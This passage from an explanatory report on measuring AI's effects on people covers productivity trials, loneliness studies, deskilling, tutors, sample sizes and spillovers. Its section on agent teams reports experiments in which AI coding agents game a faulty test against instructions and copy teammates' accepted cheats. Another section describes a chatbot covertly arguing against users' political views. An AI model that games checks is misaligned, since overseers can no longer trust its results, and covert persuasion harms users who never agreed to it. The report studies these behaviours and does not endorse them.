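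| Field testing | Use the application for a normal purpose | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

Each column covers a different application and task, so scores are comparable only within a column. Model testing gave the lowest risk scores for the trip planner and the television guide, but by far the highest for the meal planner. A developer who relied on it would have underestimated the risk of the first two applications and overestimated the risk of the meal planner.

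The fixed questions may explain some of this. There were only eight for the meal planner, and one asked for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better". An application that handles a few such requests badly will get a poor score even if few users would ever make them.

Users and experts also disagreed about risk. In field testing of the meal planner, the users' answers gave a risk of 2.03 and the experts' annotations gave 3.56. For the television guide, the users' figure was higher, at 5.00 compared with the experts' 3.58. Users know whether a response was useful to them, but they may not notice an ingredient that is dangerous for someone with coeliac disease. An assessor needs both views and should report them separately, because an average would hide the disagreement.

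The pilot showed that one programme can run all three levels of testing. It was too small to establish how much risk a score of three represents, and NIST is still working out how to express the uncertainty of the scores. An application that avoids revealing how a TV series ends may still handle medical records carelessly, so a deployer should replace the stand-in tasks with tasks from its own setting.

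### Recruited users, old models and missing control groups

Even a well-designed test with people uses volunteers and made-up tasks. Participants in the British trial received £2.25 each to imagine having an illness. Someone with a real headache may describe it better because they can feel it, or worse because they are afraid. The researchers used written scenarios to avoid harming anyone, and recommended more realistic tests only once chatbots succeed in the written ones. Many of the pooled experiments used crowdworkers, who are a poor substitute for professionals. Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did.

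Testing people is also slow. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published the results in 2026, after companies had released several newer generations of models. A deployer can't wait that long, but it can keep the cases, instructions and scoring from its first test and repeat a smaller version whenever the provider changes the model. These materials can stay in use for years, even though the results will become outdated.

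METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers between February and June 2025. The developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI. According to Fortune, the developers had expected AI to make them faster. Tasks with AI instead took 19% longer, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%.

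METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, with 57 developers, including ten from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones, though both estimates were also compatible with a small slowdown. METR thinks AI now probably speeds developers up by more than these estimates, but calls its data unreliable.

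The reason is that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work under this restriction. Others ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard to measure how long a task had taken.

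Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on 60 tasks and 50% on another 40 of the same length, for an average saving of 23%. If developers hold the 40 tasks back from the trial because they would hate to do them without AI, the measured saving will be 5%.

A participant in the first trial wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he, too, had held back important or daunting tasks for the same reason. The slowdown of 2025 may therefore also have been overstated, by an unknown amount. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the newer data and found a 6% speedup overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected to finish much faster with AI. This fits METR's suspicion that the missing tasks were the ones AI would have sped up most, but the reanalysis can't measure the speedup on tasks that nobody submitted.

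METR is considering several other designs, each with a weakness. More people would agree to give up AI for a while if trials were shorter and paid more, but each hour of work would cost more. If researchers set the tasks, developers can't hold any back, but the tasks may not resemble their real work. Assigning each person to work with or without AI for the whole trial also prevents them from choosing tasks based on whether they can use AI, but even more people may refuse to join. Researchers can also observe developers at work, but they have to guess how long the same work would have taken without AI.

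An organisation that hasn't introduced its AI yet is in a better position, because all its staff can still serve as the control group. The benefits office should time its caseworkers and count their errors before the software arrives. Half the school's classes are waiting a year for the AI maths tutor, but many of those pupils probably already have a chatbot on their phones. The deputy head should ask both groups how often they use one for homework. Otherwise, she may be comparing one AI tutor with another.

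## Measuring effects that take months to appear

Many effects of AI appear only after repeated use. A caseworker who checks every flag in the first week may stop checking once a few hundred have been correct. People may also form a habit, come to depend on a chatbot, trust it more than they should, lose a skill they no longer practise, or gradually change an opinion. An assessor who watches only one session will miss these changes and may also misjudge which version of a product is better.

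First impressions were misleading in an experiment by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal workings of one language model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and "relationship-seeking". A relationship-seeking model joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user. Each of 2,028 UK adults then talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

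In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100, but only four points more by the twentieth. The difference in attachment grew over the month, with users of the warm versions feeling sadder when conversations ended. They also became about six points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future, while a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one session showed no such effect a month later. A developer who chose a version by its first-session ratings would have overestimated how much people would keep enjoying it, and would not have known how attached they would become.

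Researchers mainly use three designs to study such changes.

| Design | What researchers compare | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial over weeks | Groups that chance assigned to different uses of AI | The groups differ only by chance at the start | People drop out, and few will follow an assigned routine for a year |
| Panel | The same people's answers, months apart | It can follow ordinary use for a year or more | People choose how much they use the AI, so causes are hard to separate |
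| Before-and-after comparison at work | The same staff before and after the AI arrived | It uses real work and existing records | Anything else that changed at the same time may explain the result |

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI studied chatbot use and loneliness in a randomised trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic.

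Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, and people socialised slightly less. Neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT, because everyone in the trial used it and the holidays or the season could have had the same effect. In a seven-day study described in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), for example, loneliness also fell in the control group, possibly because participants experienced the daily check-ins as caring.

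The nine conditions can be compared with one another. Among people with the same daily use, those with a voice ended up slightly less lonely than those with text, by 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. However, the voice also made people talk for longer (6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 4.4 with text), so adjusting for daily use compares different kinds of people. At six minutes a day, for example, it compares average voice users with unusually keen text users.

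More alarmingly, people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. But they chose how long to use it, so heavy use may not be the cause. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and then talk to ChatGPT more, and adjusting for loneliness on the first day doesn't account for this. The two questions that the team registered in advance also concerned voice and topic, not heavy use, as OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), shows.

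### Taking AI away

As AI spreads, researchers have trouble finding people who don't use it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid users to stop. They randomly assigned 625 people in the United States, who used ChatGPT mostly for practical tasks, to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers also checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

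Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, a small difference, roughly enough to move an average person from 50th to 54th place in a line of a hundred. The group also reported seeing more people in person. Some participants had asked relatives for recipes, or colleagues for ideas, instead of an AI.

The trial randomly assigned some participants to give up AI for longer, so it is better evidence of cause than the figures on heavy use. However, participants knew which group they were in, and the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus while the control group could earn $5.71. The difference in bonuses may be why 86% of the two-week group but only 74% of the control group completed the final survey. If the additional people who left the control group had become half a standard deviation less lonely, and those who stayed hadn't changed, the dropout alone would create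 a false difference of about 0.07 standard deviations. The researchers got similar estimates after reweighting their results to allow for dropout, but reweighting can only correct for characteristics they had measured. The trial also has a gap like METR's because it excluded people who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week.

Kirk and colleagues found no difference in emotional or social health between users of warm and cold versions after four weeks. The plausible range for the difference in emotional health was only −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. This doesn't contradict the deactivation trial, because using either version takes time away from being with other people.

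People's preferences seem to change sooner than their health. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), participants discussed personal dilemmas with a flattering AI over several weeks. It made them feel good in the moment but didn't strengthen their connection to the people in their lives. By the end, they were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day trial with the same nine conditions as the MIT and OpenAI trial. It reports that AI support shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it. An assessor who measured only well-being for a month could miss these changes.

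### Following users for a year

Panel surveys can follow people for longer than trials can. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed them again an average of 12 months later. People who used the app intensively at the start tended to continue, and people who used it more at the second survey had lower well-being. The researchers attribute most of this link to less time spent with other people.

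Only 439 people, or 37%, answered the second survey. If people lost interest in the survey after the app helped them make friends, the remaining respondents would look worse off than users in general. It is also hard to tell from two surveys whether heavy use reduces contact with people or whether people who have lost contact with friends turn to the app, because the researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, together with later chatbot use and well-being. With a third survey, they could check whether use in the first predicts contact in the second and well-being in the third.

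Panels can also track what people come to expect. *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking, for example, how important it is for a human teacher or an AI teacher to encourage a pupil. The answers may change as people get used to AI. A school that asked the question every year would notice if its pupils started to expect less encouragement from their teachers.

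### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether eight weeks of influence changes people's minds more than one conversation does. The study involved 3,160 registered voters in three US states. The researchers built their own chatbot platform and had participants use it for four weeks before the experiment so that they would know and trust it.

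The researchers then randomly divided them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, people in one of these two groups each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds on the same subject.

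| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Plausible range for that support | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |
| Typical number of words about basic income | 54 in each conversation that raised it | 212 |

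The chatbot did very little persuading over the eight weeks. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, although the researchers had chosen it because it fits easily into talk about work and money.

Low exposure explains only part of the result. The estimated effect on people who did receive the covert arguments was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for those whose conversations had offered the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was building up.

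Assessors shouldn't treat the length of a trial as a measure of exposure, or expect more exposure to have a proportionally larger effect. A passing remark repeated three times may not have as much effect as one serious argument. The effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, compared with 0.059 among those who had one within the last week. People weren't randomly assigned to these groups, but the pattern suggests that the effect faded.

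Fading also complicates the comparison between 1 point and 21, because the researchers measured the 21-point effect immediately after the open conversation. Some of that effect would probably disappear over time. In an earlier test on the same platform, a chatbot that praised social media shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later.

The result covers one issue that few people feel strongly about, and the researchers told the chatbot to be restrained. A company could make its chatbot push harder, but users might notice. Even in this trial, people in the covert group were somewhat more likely to find the chatbot biased and less inclined to keep using it. An assessor also cannot assume that all slow effects are small. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, where people encountered the warm behaviour in every session, attachment grew over four weeks, although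 a moderately warm version produced more attachment than the warmest one.

### Doctors' skills when the AI is off

Loss of skill is hard to detect while people are using an AI, because the AI can still help them perform better even as their own ability declines. Assessors have to test them without it.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) used existing records from four Polish clinics to study whether doctors became worse at colonoscopies without AI after working with it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The clinics introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The study compared only procedures done without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to *Augmentation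 or erosion*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. This was a fall of 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5.

The study's design leaves other explanations open. Venet Osmani, an AI researcher quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubted that a doctor with 27 years of experience could lose skill in three months. Such a doctor may instead have got into the habit of looking less carefully, which would be just as bad for the patient but easier to reverse. The patients may also have differed between the two periods.

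A Norwegian trial came to a different conclusion. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before the AI | With the AI | After the AI |
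|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the AI. Afterwards, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. The less experienced doctors' apparent gain in the last column comes partly from a change in who performed the procedures. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer in the last phase, and the gain almost disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the doctor and the patient.

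The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the results are compatible with anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. A loss of two to five percentage points would fit both countries' figures. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. For the less experienced doctors, an average of 17 months passed between the first phase and the last, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss. A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, also pointed to learning, and an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called it a reassuring signal.

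According to Allan Tucker, another of the experts at the Science Media Centre, the Polish researchers called for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI in a random order. This would control for differences in workload and season. But a crossover trial works best when the effect of one period wears off before the next begins, and a lasting loss of skill would carry over. A hospital group could instead randomly choose which clinics get the AI first, and have all its doctors assess the same recorded examinations, without AI, every few months.

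### Three AI tutors with three different results

Three randomised trials of AI tutors illustrate how much the effects of a system depend on how people use it. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, Google DeepMind (2026), which develops the Gemini tutor, reported that eight weeks of teacher-led use raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations. This was more than pupils there typically gain in a year, and stronger pupils gained most. In *One Click Away*, a study of 18 middle schools in Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) found that the learning website Khan Academy produced similarly small gains with and without an AI tutor. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared sections of the same courses, taught by 30 instructors at a US university, and found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

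The pupils in Tennessee seldom used the tutor, so that trial is better evidence of whether pupils will open such a program than of what they learn from it. If one pupil in ten used a tutor and gained 0.26 standard deviations, the average gain for all pupils would be 0.026. Supervision may explain the good result in Sierra Leone. A teacher who leads the session decides when pupils use the tutor and can stop them from copying its answers, while a university student working alone has to resist the temptation to copy.

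The three trials also measured different outcomes. A maths test at the end of eight weeks covers roughly what the pupils have just practised. A final grade may combine exams, coursework and the instructor's judgement over a whole term, so it can fall if students let the AI do the practice they needed for the exam. The trials also involved different ages, subjects and products, and nobody varied these one at a time, so these explanations remain guesses. The deputy head who is trying out a maths tutor can test some of them in her own school if she gives her termly test without the tutor and also records who used the tutor, when they used it and which teachers supervised them.

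### How many people a long trial needs

Slow effects are often small, and small effects require large trials. To compare the averages of two equal groups, researchers can estimate the number of people needed in each as

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Here *d* is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For an effect of 0.1, the formula gives about 1,570 people per group. If researchers expect 30% to drop out, they have to start with 1,570 / 0.7, or about 2,240 per group.

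| Effect (standard deviations) | People per group | If 30% drop out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 175 | 250 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 2,240 |
| 0.03 | 17,400 | 24,900 |

Many reports of "no effect" come from trials that were too small to detect one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a three-week trial in which people chatted with Replika, a companion app, or played word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships among the 183 participants, and the word games were more habit-forming. With about 90 people per group, the formula gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least 0.42, four times the size of the one in the deactivation trial.

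Researchers need far fewer people if they also measure the outcome at the start. If the first and last measurements have a correlation of *r*, the required number is multiplied by 1 − *r*², so a correlation of 0.8 reduces the 1,570 people per group to about 570. Velez and colleagues used earlier answers in this way, and their estimate had a standard error of 0.018. Comparing only the same people's final answers would have given about 0.04, and they would have needed roughly five times as many participants to get the same precision.

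Small trials also exaggerate the effects they find. Zhao and colleagues planned their sample to detect an effect of 0.3 and reported one of 0.10. Their figures imply a standard error of about 0.045, so only an estimate of about 0.09 or more could have reached significance. If the true effect were 0.05, any significant fall in loneliness they found would have been an overestimate.

Testing whole classes or clinics takes even more people. The deputy head is comparing two groups of 300 pupils. If each pupil counted separately, she could reliably detect an effect as small as 0.23. But pupils in a class share a teacher, so their results tend to be similar. With 25 pupils per class, and 15% of the variation in scores lying between classes, each group provides as much information as about 65 independent pupils. She could then reliably detect only effects of about 0.5 or larger, nearly twice the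 one in Sierra Leone. Measuring pupils before the tutor arrives and pooling results with other schools would both help.

### Updates, self-reports and when to stop

A provider may update its model during a trial. If both groups get the update at once, the comparison between them remains fair, but the result describes a mixture of versions. After five weeks, when only a third of the covert group had encountered an argument about basic income, Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to their own platform for all three groups. The last three weeks are therefore not a simple continuation of the first five. An update is a bigger problem in a before-and-after study, because researchers can't separate its effect from that of time.

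Kirk and colleagues avoided the problem by running a fixed model on their own system, but this meant testing a model much smaller than the leading ones. They partly made up for this by scoring 100 other models for warmth. A typical model from 2025 fell between their unmodified version and their moderately warm one. A deployer that can't freeze a product should at least record the date of each update.

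Self-reports can also mislead. Two weeks after the deactivation trial ended, people who had given up AI for longer reported using it much less than the control group did, but the ChatGPT records shared by 326 participants showed no significant difference. There is no such record of loneliness, but researchers can also measure behaviour. Kirk and colleagues let participants choose at the end whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds of doing so were twice as high after a month of use as after a single session.

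A trial's result can depend on when it stops measuring. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, sadness at the end of conversations rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access to the AI. A three-week trial would have missed most of this rise, though some of the rise may have been a reaction to the trial ending. In the deactivation trial, people who had given up AI for two weeks felt more competent and autonomous than the control group, but only at the follow-up two weeks later.

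Researchers who check their results ten times at regular intervals, and stop as soon as one is significant, have about a 19% chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist, instead of the intended 5%. Researchers should fix the end date in advance and plan a later follow-up. They also need a rule for stopping early if participants come to harm.

### Can developers afford long tests?

In June 2026, nine researchers published an open letter calling for behavioural science, which includes psychology and behavioural economics, to become a core part of AI evaluation. Sacher, Michie and colleagues (2026), in *The missing discipline in AI*, argue that developers measure accuracy and user satisfaction but rarely check for over-reliance, anxiety or loss of confidence, even though such effects are often predictable. They make five recommendations:

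1. Developers and deployers should test how a system affects behaviour before release, and over time if people will use it repeatedly.
2. Behavioural scientists should take part from the design stage onwards.
3. Funders should set aside money for this work.
4. Researchers should agree on shared scenarios and measures.
5. Institutions should train people to work across disciplines.

The cost depends on which tests a developer runs. A developer can try out a set of scenarios in days, and the letter recommends simulated users only as an exploratory addition. A long trial is more expensive. To detect an effect of 0.1 after 30% dropout, it would need 4,480 people in two groups. Paying each person the $100 that participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial received would alone cost $448,000. A good measurement at the start, with the correlation of 0.8 used above, would reduce this to about $160,000.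 A large AI company can easily pay that, but a benefits office can't, and having a hundred offices repeat the same study would be wasteful.

Sacher and colleagues accept that the effort should be proportionate to the risk, how intensively people use the system and how sensitive the setting is. But they don't say what the thresholds should be or who should pay when a provider sells to many small deployers. They expect early evaluation to be cheaper than dealing with harm later, which is plausible, but they give no figures. Their fourth recommendation will also take time. In the letter, they propose "psychological competence" as a name for what AI evaluations should cover, but admit that nobody has validated it as a measurable concept.

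Speed is a harder problem than money. Even the quick study by Velez and colleagues took five months from first enrolment to publication, and a provider may not wait that long. One solution is a staggered release, in which a random half of willing users get the new version eight weeks after the others. This gives the provider a control group without delaying the release for everyone. The provider would still have to ask users about their lives as well as their satisfaction, and some in the waiting group would probably switch to a competitor.

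Waiting for long-term evidence before using an AI can also harm patients. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in about 76 more patients per thousand when they had the AI. A hospital that didn't use it until someone had established whether it erodes doctors' skills would have missed those polyps. The hospital could instead use the AI and have each doctor do some examinations without it every month, provided that someone compares the results and has the authority to act on them.

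## Measuring effects on groups, markets and institutions

Even a long trial of individual users can give the wrong answer about what happens when everyone in a society uses the same system. Suppose 100 equally qualified people apply for 10 jobs, and researchers randomly choose 50 to use an AI that writes application letters. The people with AI letters get eight of the jobs and the others get two, so the success rates are 16% and 4%. The trial is sound, and a company could truthfully advertise that its product quadrupled people's chances. But if all 100 use the AI, they still compete for 10 jobs, so each has a 10% chance, the same as before anyone had it.

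Users gained six percentage points over that 10%, and non-users lost six. The size of the advantage also depends on how many people have the AI. If an AI letter carries four times the weight of an ordinary one, and chances are proportional to weight, then with *u* users among the 100 applicants, a user's chance is 40/(100 + 3*u*) and a non-user's is 10/(100 + 3*u*).

| Applicants with AI | Chance with AI | Chance without AI | Difference a trial would find |
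|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10% | – |
| 10 | 31% | 8% | 23 points |
| 50 | 16% | 4% | 12 points |
| 90 | 11% | 3% | 8 points |
| 100 | 10% | – | – |

Three trials of the same product could therefore produce three different estimates of its effect, none of them the zero effect that applies once everyone has it. The table also shows why people would adopt the AI anyway. Someone who doesn't adopt it when 90 others have it has a 3% chance.

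The example assumes a fixed number of jobs. If better letters helped employers find suitable people, firms might hire more. If all the letters sounded alike, employers might make worse choices. Comparing applicants with each other would not reveal either change, because both would affect the whole market.

### Randomising schools and towns instead of people

A comparison of individuals relies on the assumption that one person's result doesn't depend on who else received the treatment. Statisticians call this assumption "no interference", and an effect that breaks it is a spillover. The school with the AI maths tutor has this problem, even though half of its classes are waiting a year for the tutor and serve as a comparison group. If the homework club empties and closes, the waiting classes lose it too. Their homework may then suffer as much as that of the classes with the tutor, and a comparison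 of the two groups would show no harm.

Researchers can allow for spillovers by changing what they randomise.

| Design | How it works | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole groups | Chance decides which schools or towns get the AI, and everyone there gets it | The total effect, including spillovers inside each school or town | There are few groups, and people cross their borders |
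| Varied share of users | Chance gives each town a share of users, such as 0%, 50% or 100%, and then picks the people | What happens to non-users as adoption grows | It needs many towns |
| Staggered introduction | Every group gets the AI, in a random order | The effect, while later groups are still waiting | Nobody is left to compare with at the end |

A trial comparing whole towns would give the right answer about the job letters if people only looked for work where they lived. Applicants would have a 10% chance of success whether everyone in their town had the AI or nobody did.

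Economists have tested help for job seekers by varying the share of people who are offered it. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied a French job-search programme for young, educated people. They assigned each of 235 local areas a share of job seekers to be offered help, from none to all, and chose the recipients at random. Eight months later, those offered help were more likely to have a stable job, but part of their gain came at the expense of job seekers in the same areas who were not offered it. The programme did not involve AI, but an AI provider that sells help with job applications could use the same design.

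Randomising towns instead of individuals greatly reduces the effective sample size. If each town has *m* participants, and a share *ρ* of the variation in outcomes lies between towns, *N* people provide only as much information as *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent people. With 20 towns, 1,000 people in each and a *ρ* of 1%, the 20,000 participants provide as much information as about 1,820 independent people. Ten times as many people per town would raise this only to about 1,980. Researchers therefore need more towns, which a deployer that works in only one town can't supply.

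A staggered introduction is often easier to arrange, because most organisations can't install a system everywhere on the same day. The order has to be random, since the keenest offices would otherwise go first. Researchers also have to compare new users with groups that are still waiting. If they instead use early groups whose effects are still growing as controls for later ones, they will get the size of the effect wrong and possibly its direction.

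Introducing software at different offices in random order could reveal its effect on people who disappear from the benefits office's records. Suppose a ministry introduces fraud-checking software at 100 offices this way and counts applications per thousand low-income residents. If the software deters eligible people from applying, applications will fall at the offices that have it and hold steady at those still waiting for it.

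### Better stories that are more alike

Some effects of AI appear only when many people's work is compared, so researchers can't find them by scoring one person's work at a time. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked 293 people to write a story of about eight sentences. Some wrote unaided, some could request one plot idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories and found those with AI ideas more creative on average. The least creative writers gained most. But the stories written with AI ideas resembled one another more than the unaided ones did.

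Each writer was right to accept the help. The result would please an editor who wanted one story, but perhaps not one who wanted fifty for an anthology.

Later experiments suggest that the sameness depends on how people get their ideas. *Using Generative AI Personas Increases Collective Diversity in Human Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) modified the experiment by having the model write its plots as ten characters with different backgrounds and tastes. The finished stories were as varied as those people wrote alone. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2025), more than 800 people thought of unusual uses for everyday objects after seeing earlier ideas, some of them from ChatGPT. High exposure to AI ideas made the collection of ideas more varied but did not make individual ideas more creative.

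An assessor therefore can't use a product's effect on quality to predict its effect on variety. A school could measure both by marking each essay and comparing essays from the same class with one another. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether a whole literature becomes more uniform when millions of people take ideas from a few models.

### AI agents that cheat in a team

AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision, can also influence one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether cheating spreads among them. The agents received programming problems with a faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

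In many of the experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier work. The figures below come from several experiments, mostly with one OpenAI model.

| What the agent had | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No team | 7% |
| No team, but a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with a cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
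| A record with a cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

A developer who tested these agents alone would have concluded that they rarely cheat. In the second row, one sentence about the acceptance rule was enough to make cheating common even without a team. An assessor who compares agents alone with agents in a team should therefore give both the same instructions.

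The record may encourage copying by signalling permission, by supplying working code, or both. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, which suggests that permission plays a part. But most agents still copied, and a teammate's cheat was also the only example of code that passed, because every correct solution failed the faulty test. Rejecting a cheat is therefore not enough if other agents can still read the code. Warnings from honest agents helped more. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and two after two warnings.

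Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. One agent in each network always cheated. In networks without warnings, cheating rose from 11% in the round after that agent first cheated to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The results don't apply to every model or task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, although other researchers had found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. A benefits office that wanted several agents to check documents together would have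 to test the whole team on its own files, with the shared record switched on.

### Systems that learn from the people they influence

People and AI systems can also influence each other in a loop. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes this loop in recommender systems, which suggest things such as videos, products or routes. People's choices become training data, the retrained system makes new suggestions, and these affect people's next choices. Librarians and advertisers also influence people, but a recommender reaches far more people, records what each one does and can be retrained with little human oversight.

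Predictive policing shows how a feedback loop can mislead an assessor. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but the records happen to show 11 crimes in one and 10 in the other. Each day the software sends a patrol to the district with more recorded crime, and the patrol finds and records one crime there. After 100 days the records show 111 crimes in one district and 10 in the other. If the assessor checks the software against these records, it will appear to have been right every day, because the police looked for crime only where it sent them.

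Pedreschi and colleagues discuss a simulation by Ensign and colleagues that worked in roughly this way and produced a distribution of crime quite unlike the historical one. Ensign and colleagues corrected the problem in their model with a small change to how newly discovered crimes affected the next deployment, so that patrols in a district no longer kept attracting more patrols there. For the Chicago heat maps, an assessor could ask which police records came from patrols that the maps had prompted.

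Online shops are another case where individual and collective effects can go in opposite directions. Recommendations such as "people who bought this also bought that" may increase the variety in each person's purchases while reducing it across all customers. Suppose ten readers each buy two books, all different, so that together they buy 20 titles. With recommendations, each buys three books, all from the same five bestsellers. Each reader now buys a wider range of books, but the group buys only five titles instead of 20.

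To measure the feedback loop between a recommender system and its users, researchers need to know what the system recommended, how people reacted, and when and on what data the company retrained it. Pedreschi and colleagues found that existing data usually contain only people's choices. Companies hold the rest and rarely publish it. Researchers can't tell from choices alone whether people bought a bestseller because they wanted it or because the system showed them nothing else.

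Experiments on a platform solve part of this problem. Twitter gave some users a personalised timeline and others a chronological one, and found that personalisation amplified political messages, especially those of mainstream right-wing parties compared with the left. But users in both groups followed people who could see which posts had become popular under personalisation. If those people changed what they wrote as a result, both groups saw the changed posts, and the comparison missed that part of the effect.

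### The case for society-centred AI

Pedreschi and colleagues use these loops to argue for "society-centred AI". They say that feedback affects the well-being of societies as well as individuals, that managing it requires new research methods, and that technology can't solve the problem without legal and political action. In *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence*, Wang, Cooper and Eby (2024) make a similar case about ChatGPT. They object that developers test whether answers are helpful, true and harmless for a single user, as if that were enough to take care of society.

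| | Human-centred AI, as developers usually practise it | Society-centred AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Direct users | Direct users and people affected indirectly |
| Relationship studied | Person and AI | People with one another, or with institutions such as courts and schools |
| Methods | User tests; reducing bias, toxic content and errors | Long observation on site, work with affected groups, large-scale statistics |
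| Period | Mostly short | Short and long |

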